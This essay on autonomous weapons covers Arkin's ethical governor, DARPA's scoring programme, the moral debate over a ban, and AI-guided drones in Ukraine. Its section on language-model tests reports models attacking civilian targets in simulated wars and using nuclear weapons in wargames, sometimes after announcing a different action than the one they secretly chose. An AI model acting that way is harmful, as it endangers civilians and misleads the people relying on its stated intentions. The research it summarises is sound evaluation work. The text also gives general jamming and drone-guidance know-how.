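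Human commanders have no official formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and two of them may judge the same strike differently. Software has a formula that people can read, criticize and change, which is an advantage over a commander's intuition. But a commander can also consider factors that nobody thought to program into the software.

Arkin replied to Sharkey partly by predicting that sensors and software would improve enough. Arkin also stressed that the robot holds its fire when it is unsure, and proposed using such robots alongside soldiers for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or finding a sniper, rather than to replace an army. Restricting the robot to narrow tasks is the better answer, because in a small area with few civilians, a larger share of the people it meets are combatants and questions of proportionality seldom arise. But keeping the mission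 lawful then depends mainly on the people who choose it, with the governor as a backup.

### Measuring a weapon's ethics

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) tries to measure how well an autonomous weapon behaves. The programme does not develop autonomous systems itself, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks for a way to score both the ethical difficulty of a situation and a weapon's readiness to handle it. The scoring is modelled on "technology readiness levels", the scale engineers use to rate how mature an invention is.

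Contractors take the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and break each one down into things a computer can record during a simulation. DARPA's targets are for a test to be able to score 80% of scenarios and return the correct level in 68% of trials by the end of the first year, with both figures rising to 95% by the end of the second. The call describes adherence to "the commander's intent" as a key part of the programme, so a weapon's ethical score will partly measure how well it obeys its commander.

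DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. One team is from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The programme has two twelve-month phases, so it would finish around the end of 2026.

The most detailed published result, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), is probably a product of the programme, since it acknowledges DARPA funding and uses the same five principles and a similar readiness scale. It scores ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. For a drone that has to recognize vehicles, it rates rain, fog, altitude and hours from noon, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the whole scenario. For example, a flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, with fog at level 2 and rain at level 1, gets a difficulty of 20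 because rain that light is rated only 20.

Taking the lowest rating prevents a drone from earning a high certificate in conditions that were partly easy. But it also gives a flight through the thickest fog a difficulty of 10 if it takes place at noon, when the light is best. In this table, "ethical difficulty" depends mostly on how well the drone can see. Other parts of the test vary how many civilians are nearby and how close they are.

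A drone's score can also rise when it fails a test item. Its overall score is the lowest difficulty among the items it passes, and failed items don't count. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes three items with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. On its next run it fails the easiest item, and its score rises to 50. A second figure, called confidence, falls from 100% to about 67% to record the failure, but an official who looked only at the score would conclude that the drone had improved.

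Diller and colleagues used 215 set-ups to try the method on a simulated quadcopter that searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone was good at recognizing civilians, enemies and objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians next to them, even in the easy scenarios. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The drone would have passed a test of recognition alone, and its failure suggests that better classifiers will not by themselves make a weapon take precautions.

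The Pentagon's own testers are the intended users of these scores. Nothing in the programme requires them to reject a weapon that scores badly.

### Language models that know the rules

Arkin's team had to turn each rule into a logical condition by hand, but language models can work from the law's English text. Armed forces are considering using them for planning and advice. Since 2025, researchers have tested the models on the laws of war, checked whether they refuse unlawful requests, and studied what they do when they have to choose targets themselves.

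Language models can answer most questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents. Scores ranged from 81.1% for the small Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. In one question, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death rules out an attack and that civilians have no protection at all. A model can choose the correct answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

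Models also refuse most requests that are plainly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for unlawful help, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of them, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 98%. But the requests were blatant, and an officer who wanted something unlawful would seldom ask for it so openly.

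*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested the models' decisions in 90 simulations of a crisis that could lead to an air war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. For 14 turns, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military bases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 hit at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. The average expected toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

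All three tests included GPT-4o. The model answered 95.4% of the questions correctly and refused almost every unlawful request, yet it attacked civilian targets in about one simulation in three. This was partly because the list of actions presented a strike on a refugee camp as an ordinary option. A planning tool could leave such targets off the list, which is what Arkin's prohibitions do. Even so, the result shows that a model's answers about the law poorly predict its choices under pressure.

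*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on plans the models made themselves, in response to 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. When the researchers compressed them further to save memory, one's rate fell to 7.5%.

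The small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link must rely on its onboard computer. They were also slow, taking about half a minute per decision before compression, and some recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The large models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several aims competed. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across all nine models, at 38% of the total.

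Military lawyers wrote the checklists for grading these plans, but three of the nine language models being tested did the grading. The checklists also had to set a limit on acceptable harm, so the proportionality scores measure agreement with the lawyers' judgment of how much harm was too much. Models that refused more often did not necessarily show better judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude complied with the law more often.

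### Simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models act as leaders of countries in simulated conflicts. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented nations, in rare cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that same year that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

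Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

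Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less escalation in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 76 separate escalation scenarios. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. The rest probably comes from how the situation develops over a game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game where it faced losing at a fixed time. Testing it only on single questions would not have revealed this.

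Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such a model would be hard to certify under any readiness scale, because a commander who repeated a question might get the opposite advice. Arkin's governor, by contrast, always gives the same verdict for the same evidence, so a reviewer can trace a bad decision to a particular rule, a number in the table or a sensor error.

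## The campaign for a ban: moral arguments for and against

Many critics of autonomous weapons would want to ban them even if engineers could write software that followed the laws of war perfectly. In September 2009 Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In its mission statement, which Asaro (2012) quotes in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the committee asked states to discuss a prohibition and insisted that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

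Larger organisations took up the cause three years later. In October 2012, seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Stop Killer Robots, *Our campaign and call to action*, 2013). The next month Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign until 2021, published *Losing Humanity* (2012), in which it urged governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" pre-emptively. The campaign went public in April 2013 and asked for a treaty against developing, producing or using these weapons. Some of its members had already helped to win treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

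Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) applies the term "fully autonomous" only to weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Meaningful human control means that a person understands each use of force and can direct or stop it. A ship's gun in automatic mode could therefore fall outside the ban if the sailor watching the screen had time to stop it.

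Scientists joined in 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for an open letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has more than 34,000 signatures, calls for a ban only on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It does not define "offensive", although most states describe their own weapons as defensive.

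A second letter followed in 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons* (2017) counted 116 signatories from 26 countries, all founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In the text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the signatories implore states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but never use the word "ban". The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) noted that the press release did use the word, and repeated it in its own headline, so most readers would have thought the letter was stronger than it was.

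### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

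1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can justly bear that responsibility.
3. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", Sparrow writes, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

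Sparrow defends the second premise by considering each party that might be blamed. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience will act in ways they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

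Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing weapons, but argues that it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders then influence what the machine does without determining it, so punishing the officer would mean punishing someone for another agent's decision.

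The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. But punishment has to make the offender suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family. If one ever could, it would have moral claims of its own, and sending it into battle would again put a soldier's life at risk, which the robots were supposed to prevent.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to act outside their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same example to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children committed. They argue that anyone who gives a weapon to an agent that lacks the competence to use it is responsible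 for the result, even if the agent is partly independent, and conclude that generals and politicians would be responsible for their robots in the same way. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also places responsibility in the chain of command, where several people can share it for one act.

The Kony case is easier than Sparrow's, because Kony wanted the killings. Suppose instead that a careful commander knows from tests that a weapon attacks surrendering troops once in 1,000 missions, and launches it anyway. Convicting the commander of murder would be unjust, but a tribunal could fairly hold the commander responsible for taking that risk and ask whether the mission justified it. Sparrow's dilemma, that we must wrong either the victims or the commander, assumes that the commander has to answer for the massacre as if he or she had ordered it.

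The families of the dead soldiers would learn who took the risk, but not who decided to kill these particular men after they had surrendered, because no person did. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. It also cites evidence that ordinary people readily spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on any proposed solution to the moral problem.

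### Dignity

Asaro and Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful executions, put the objection in terms of the victim's dignity. Their argument, in outline:

1. Killing a person is compatible with that person's dignity only if a human being has considered whether to take that life.
2. A fully autonomous weapon kills without anyone having done so.
3. Such killing therefore violates human dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

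Asaro supports the first premise by comparing war with a court. A defendant's right to due process is a right to have people examine the case and question whether the rules fit it. A program that reached the correct verdict more often than judges do would still deny the defendant that right. Asaro thinks the laws of war similarly require someone to judge proportionality by deliberating about the lives at stake, rather than by following a prescribed calculation. A commander can pass that duty to a subordinate, who is also a responsible human, but not to a machine. Asaro therefore wants a treaty to require an informed human decision "in each and every use of force".

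Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can target properly from the question of whether they should. Heyns asks only that machines target as well as people, who break the laws of war disturbingly often. One could test this by seeing whether experts can tell the results of machine attacks from those of human attacks. But Heyns argues that full autonomy violates the rights to life and dignity even if machines pass this test and save lives. Heyns accepts some autonomy in weapons that remain under meaningful human control, and considers a blanket ban on autonomy too blunt.

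The usual reply is that killing people with bombs and mines does not respect their dignity either. An artillery crew shells a map reference and never sees the people there. Simpson and Müller say that only nostalgia for medieval chivalry would make artillery seem unethical today, and they expect people to get used to robots as well. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as with insults. They compare the horror of being killed by a robot to the dislike of taxes that leads some people to pay more for a product as long as none of the money goes to the government.

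Getting used to something does not make it right. The comparison with artillery is the stronger part of the reply, because defenders of the dignity argument must then say what a human being has to consider before an attack. If a human must consider each victim, the argument condemns most shelling and bombing as well as autonomous weapons. If a human need only consider the attack as a whole, then a commander who has studied a valley and sends in a munition for ten minutes to destroy the tanks there may have considered enough. Critics can answer the comparison with mines more easily. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody decides who dies, and most states have banned them.

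Heyns confines the dignity argument to force against human beings, so it does not rule out a gun that shoots down missiles. The argument can still apply to weapons with a person in the loop. Asaro describes a badly trained operator who watches a list of targets scroll past and presses a button for each one, and considers such a person no better than an automaton.

### Acting for the right reasons

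The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that there is something wrong with autonomous killing even when the target is lawful and the machine makes no mistake. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and enlists when his country goes to war against them for a just cause. He follows every order and kills only lawful targets. Most of us would still rather not send him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. In their view, a person who kills ought to do so for reasons that justify it. A machine has no moral reasons, so, unlike a conscientious soldier, it never meets this standard.

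They also argue that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a set of rules, so no programmer could write it into a machine. Language models weaken this argument because they learn from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. But they have attacked civilian targets in simulated wars, which does not suggest that they have learned good judgment. The argument about reasons is unaffected, since it does not depend on how the software works.

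*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects both their case and Sparrow's, and argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One argument for this view depends on whether the weapon is a tool or an agent. If it is a tool, like a guided missile, the motives that matter are those of the person who uses it. The comparison with the racist soldier holds only if the weapon is an agent with attitudes towards its victims, and a munition that matches radar signals has none.

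Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support a ban by itself. Purves and his colleagues describe the wrong as *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against using the weapon but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a country that could save a thousand civilians by sending the racist soldier should probably send him.

### Easier wars and mass killing

Other objections concern the wider effects of autonomous weapons, beyond any single attack. One is that these weapons make it easier to start a war. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers will die, and far fewer would die if robots fought in their place, so governments with robots will fight more often. Asaro makes this argument, it appears in the 2015 letter, and Simpson and Müller concede that it is serious.

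The argument that autonomous weapons make war more likely by putting fewer soldiers at risk also applies to anything else that keeps soldiers out of danger. A government that sends remotely piloted drones risks no more of its own people than one that sends autonomous ones, so a ban on autonomy alone would leave most of the problem in place. Fear of casualties can also keep a government out of a war it ought to fight. Robots might make states more willing to stop a massacre abroad.

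Asaro's worry about accidental war is more specific to autonomy. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points, or 9%. Two countries' autonomous weapons could also react to each other and escalate a border incident before any politician knew about it. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but the two countries may have no similar way to halt the escalation. This risk is a reason to keep autonomous weapons from starting hostilities, but less of a reason to stop a ship from using them to defend itself in a war already under way.

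Russell's main concern is scale. A massacre with rifles requires many shooters, and some may refuse. Remotely piloted drones need operators too. If each weapon finds its own victims, the number of people a small group can kill depends only on how many weapons it can buy. Ten people with 100,000 small armed drones could attempt what once took an army. The letter Russell prompted warns that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists and warlords, and that they are ideal for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

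A ban could limit the mass production of autonomous weapons even though terrorists would not obey it. A group with some skill could still fit explosives to commercial drones and add software that recognises people, but it would make only dozens, perhaps hundreds. Making hundreds of thousands requires factories, which a treaty can close or at least keep from selling openly. Asaro similarly argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have not eliminated these weapons but have made them harder to manufacture at a profit. The letter compares autonomous weapons to chemical weapons, which chemists helped to ban.

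This objection supports the clearest prohibition of any, because it applies to a specific type of weapon, one that is small, cheap, and made to kill people. It gives little reason to ban an expensive autonomous submarine.

### Fear, anger and the soldiers in Iraq

Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons starts from how badly soldiers sometimes behave. In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed more than 1,700 soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians, for example by needlessly hitting someone or damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent civilian. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

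Arkin infers that a robot could do better than a human soldier. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting another two seconds could be fatal. A robot can wait, since nobody dies if it guesses wrong and the car explodes. It also would not seek revenge for dead friends. If armies ought to fight in the way that harms the fewest innocent people, and robots would harm fewer than soldiers do, then armies ought to use robots. On this view, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Heyns, who opposes full autonomy, grants that machines may avoid mistakes and even atrocities that stem from fear, fatigue or revenge.

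The survey supports this less than it first appears to. It shows that anger and abuse are associated, but much of the abuse it recorded happened at close quarters, in searches and at checkpoints, where an armed drone would not replace the soldier. It did not measure how often troops chose the wrong target, and it could not compare them with robots because nobody had tested robots in such conditions.

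Calm people following orders committed many of the worst atrocities, so anger is not the only cause. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, because official authorisation and routine wear away moral restraint. It also argues that the humanitarian case for such weapons is too idealised. A robot that feels no anger also feels no pity, so pity would not stop it from firing on a crowd if a government ordered it to. Arkin's ethical governor would block such an attack only if the government had left the relevant constraint switched on.

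Asaro argues that if software could tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, an army could have it advise soldiers and leave the decision with a person. Remote control would also remove much of the soldiers' fear without automating anything. This is persuasive when there is time to take advice. Sparrow, although a critic of these weapons, explains that armies may not settle for this because battles are becoming too fast for humans to react, and an enemy can jam the radio link that a remote operator depends on.

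### The duty to protect soldiers

In 2010, before his paper with Purves and Jenkins, Strawser argued that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft where they can, because a commander should not order anyone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the mission requires it. On this view, sending a crewed aircraft when a drone could do the job as well is wrong, just as it would be wrong to send a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand when a bomb-disposal robot was available.

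The principle is hard to dispute when the war itself is just. But it supports autonomous weapons only where remote control would not keep soldiers safe, since an operator in a distant control room is already out of danger. It is a strong reason for autonomy when jamming forces operators to work near the front, or when an army would have to send troops because its remote-controlled machines could not function. Even then, it assumes that the robot does the job as well as the soldier would, including sparing civilians. If the robot is worse at sparing civilians, the army protects its own people by shifting the danger to those civilians.

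### How much risk is tolerable?

Simpson and Müller approach this problem by starting with ordinary engineering. A bridge has to withstand the loads and floods that a reasonable standard specifies. If it collapses because the builder used too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level". A robot might meet its tolerance level and still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. If that level were morally acceptable, nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

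Civilians could object that they never agreed to this risk and that only the other side's soldiers gain from it. Simpson and Müller examine when this objection holds by comparing ways of protecting 20 million people from some danger, a comparison partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
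| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E but is unfair, because it puts a million people in five times as much danger as before to make the rest safer. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone better off than they would have been without it. Simpson and Müller think using robots can resemble G. The soldiers of the country that owns the robots face no risk, and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human troops.

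Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be a civilian's risk of unjust death when only human troops fight, and *r*<sub>2</sub> the risk when robots take part. A country may use the robots only if

$$r_2 < r_1$$

and only if *r*<sub>2</sub> is as low as technology allows. A robot that merely matched soldiers would fail. Governments would have to test and license each type of weapon before use, and Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban."

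Simpson and Müller's argument answers the complaint about unfairness well, but it compares two ways of fighting the same war, so it doesn't account for what happens if robots also make wars more frequent. Suppose robots cut civilian deaths in the average war by a quarter but lead to 50% more wars. Total civilian deaths would then rise by about 12% (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). Simpson and Müller acknowledge that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they list the danger of more wars among the questions they leave open.

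Whether *r*<sub>2</sub> is below *r*<sub>1</sub> also depends on the place. They expect robots to meet this condition in air combat, under water and in nearly empty country. Their more ambitious example is a robot that attacks pick-up trucks mounted with machine guns in areas where Islamic State operates. Other armed groups in Syria, some of them fighting Islamic State, drove the same kind of truck.

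### If the machines became better than soldiers

Heyns thinks the debate will keep returning to the question of what to do if autonomous weapons clearly become better than people at targeting. Better targeting would remove most objections about misidentified civilians, but not the arguments about dignity and reasons, which don't depend on mistakes. Technical progress would strengthen some objections. Sparrow's responsibility gap widens as machines become more independent, and a drone that recognises people reliably is more useful for mass murder than one that often misses.

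An objection that would still apply if the technology improved does not necessarily justify a total ban. The dignity argument supports a ban on weapons that target people, and Russell's argument supports a ban on even making small, cheap ones. Neither is a reason to forbid guns that shoot down missiles. The responsibility gap justifies requiring a named person to accept the risk of each launch, and banning only machines too unpredictable for anyone to judge that risk. Complaints about errors justify limits on where an army may use a weapon, which states could relax as the weapons improved.

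Human Rights Watch argues for an absolute ban because, in its view, armies do not keep to limits of this kind. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in a desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Once a weapon is in the arsenal, Human Rights Watch argues, commanders will use it beyond the few situations that justified buying it. This prediction is plausible for portable weapons. It fits large ship-defence guns less well, since navies have had them for decades and have mostly used them far from civilians.

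Opponents of a ban also argue that somebody will build the weapons anyway. Sparrow expects that once one country has weapons that need no supervision, every other country will have a strong incentive to follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the question of whether it is ethical for a state to hold back alone, since its restraint may endanger its own citizens. This concern counts against unilateral bans much more than against treaties, whose purpose is to let states hold back together. Asaro denies that any technology is inevitable. Simpson and Müller oppose a ban, but point out that many states gave up anti-personnel mines despite the same temptation.

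The campaign now asks for regulation as well as a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* describes a coalition of more than 300 organisations that wants a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. The coalition has also extended its work to targeting and decision-support systems, which leave the final decision to a person. As Sparrow noted in 2007, a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile makes the final decision but has little way of knowing whether the software is right.

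## Drones in the war in Ukraine: why armies hand over more of the decision

Russia and Ukraine both began their drone war with aircraft that people steered by hand, and both have since let software control the last part of many flights. By 2026, each was also testing drones that pick their own targets. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Ukraine's shift as driven by the enemy, the market and foreign export controls rather than by a formal strategy.

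Drones matter more in this war than in any before it. An essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) attributes 90% of destroyed Russian armoured vehicles and 80% of Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote the essay and discloses in it that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine.

### How a piloted attack works and why it often fails

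The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. Typically a reconnaissance drone finds a target, such as a truck, and a crew some kilometres away launches the FPV drone. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the truck, destroying both. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio.

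Operators told CSIS that such missions typically succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed 30% to 50% of the time. Part of the reason is that the signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres. A hill or a row of houses can also block the signal as the drone descends, though a unit with a relay can send the signal over the obstacle.

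Then there is jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable transmitters that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. These jammers can be weak because they are so close to the drone. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away, the jammer is 200 metres away and both transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone

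$$\left(\frac{10{,}000}{200}\right)^2 = 2{,}500$$

times as strongly as the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail just when the pilot needs it most.

### Guidance for the last stretch

Engineers get round this by attaching a module, usually a chip and sometimes a camera, as a speaker explains in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The pilot still flies the drone to within sight of the truck, marks the truck on the screen and confirms the attack. The software then looks for the same object in each new video frame. If the truck drifts left in the picture, the software turns the drone left, and it keeps correcting until impact, even if the radio link fails.

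*Ukranian Drones* describes one such attack in 2025, on a building that Russian soldiers were using. Piloted drones had already missed it. A pilot called Lipa flipped a switch to release a Bumblebee, a quadcopter made by Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone lost contact with the crew on its way down, but it continued, hit an outside wall and exploded. The crew could not tell whether anyone inside was hurt.

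A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses a 250-metre jamming zone in nine seconds, so to beat a local jammer, software only has to steer it for that long towards a target a person has already chosen. But according to CSIS, the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two in good conditions. At the same speed, a drone takes 72 seconds to fly two kilometres. If the link fails at the start of that run and a bus then pulls up beside the target, nobody can call off the attack, even though the rules on precautions may require it.

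The military benefit looks large. CSIS puts the success rate at 70% to 80% with guidance, compared with 10% to 20% without it, and reports that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews, many with manufacturers, and count a drone as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Units may also save guided drones for the attacks most likely to work, which would inflate their success rate. Even if the true improvement were half as big, armies would want guidance modules.

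The price they should be willing to pay depends on the pilot. If a plain drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, each hit costs *c*/*p*<sub>0</sub> on average. A module that costs *m* and raises the probability to *p*<sub>1</sub> saves money when

$$m < c\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance gives a 75% hit rate. A guidance module is then worth up to $2,000 for a novice who hits 15% of the time, and about $440 for an expert who hits 40% of the time. Ukrainian makers use small, inexpensive chips, while the Nvidia computer found in some Russian drones costs several hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). At several hundred dollars, guidance is well worth buying for novices and roughly breaks even for experts.

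Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military hoped to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million (reported in Breaking Defense, 2025). According to published counts, one manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, has delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules, though that number probably comes from the company.

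In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reported that Russia and Ukraine were both adding limited machine learning to new drones for narrow tasks such as steering the final approach. A year later people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand most of the way, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine (Valle, 2026). In August 2026 an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said that more and more drones could finish an attack after jamming had cut their link to the operator (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

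### From following a target to finding one

A drone that follows the truck its pilot marked still has a human in the loop, but it becomes an autonomous weapon if the pilot sends it to an area and the software decides which truck to hit.

Drones that need a pilot to confirm the target are technically close to drones that do not. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that, by the company's account, detects targets and locks on from a kilometre away, hits within about 90 centimetres and can follow vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. Its software recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, and also civilian cars and minivans. The company told CSIS that it is working towards a drone that flies to a zone, finds a target and attacks it without any communication. It already has most of the components, so the main change would be to remove the pilot's confirmation.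 A rule that banned drones without this step would largely regulate a software setting.

The pilot's confirmation can also become a formality. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a report on Ukrainian forces' use of AI, quotes an enthusiast who says that you may not see the target, while the AI spots it a kilometre away and draws a square around it. A pilot who approves a square around something too small to make out is trusting the classifier, much as Sparrow's fighter pilot trusts the hostile icon.

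### Too few pilots and too little time

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and the Ukrainian officers whom CSIS interviewed want to replace people on the battlefield with machines. Autonomous guidance helps by shortening pilot training. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while learning to fly one by hand takes many hours of practice.

In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People operated all of the machines remotely. Fighting this way spares infantry but requires many operators.

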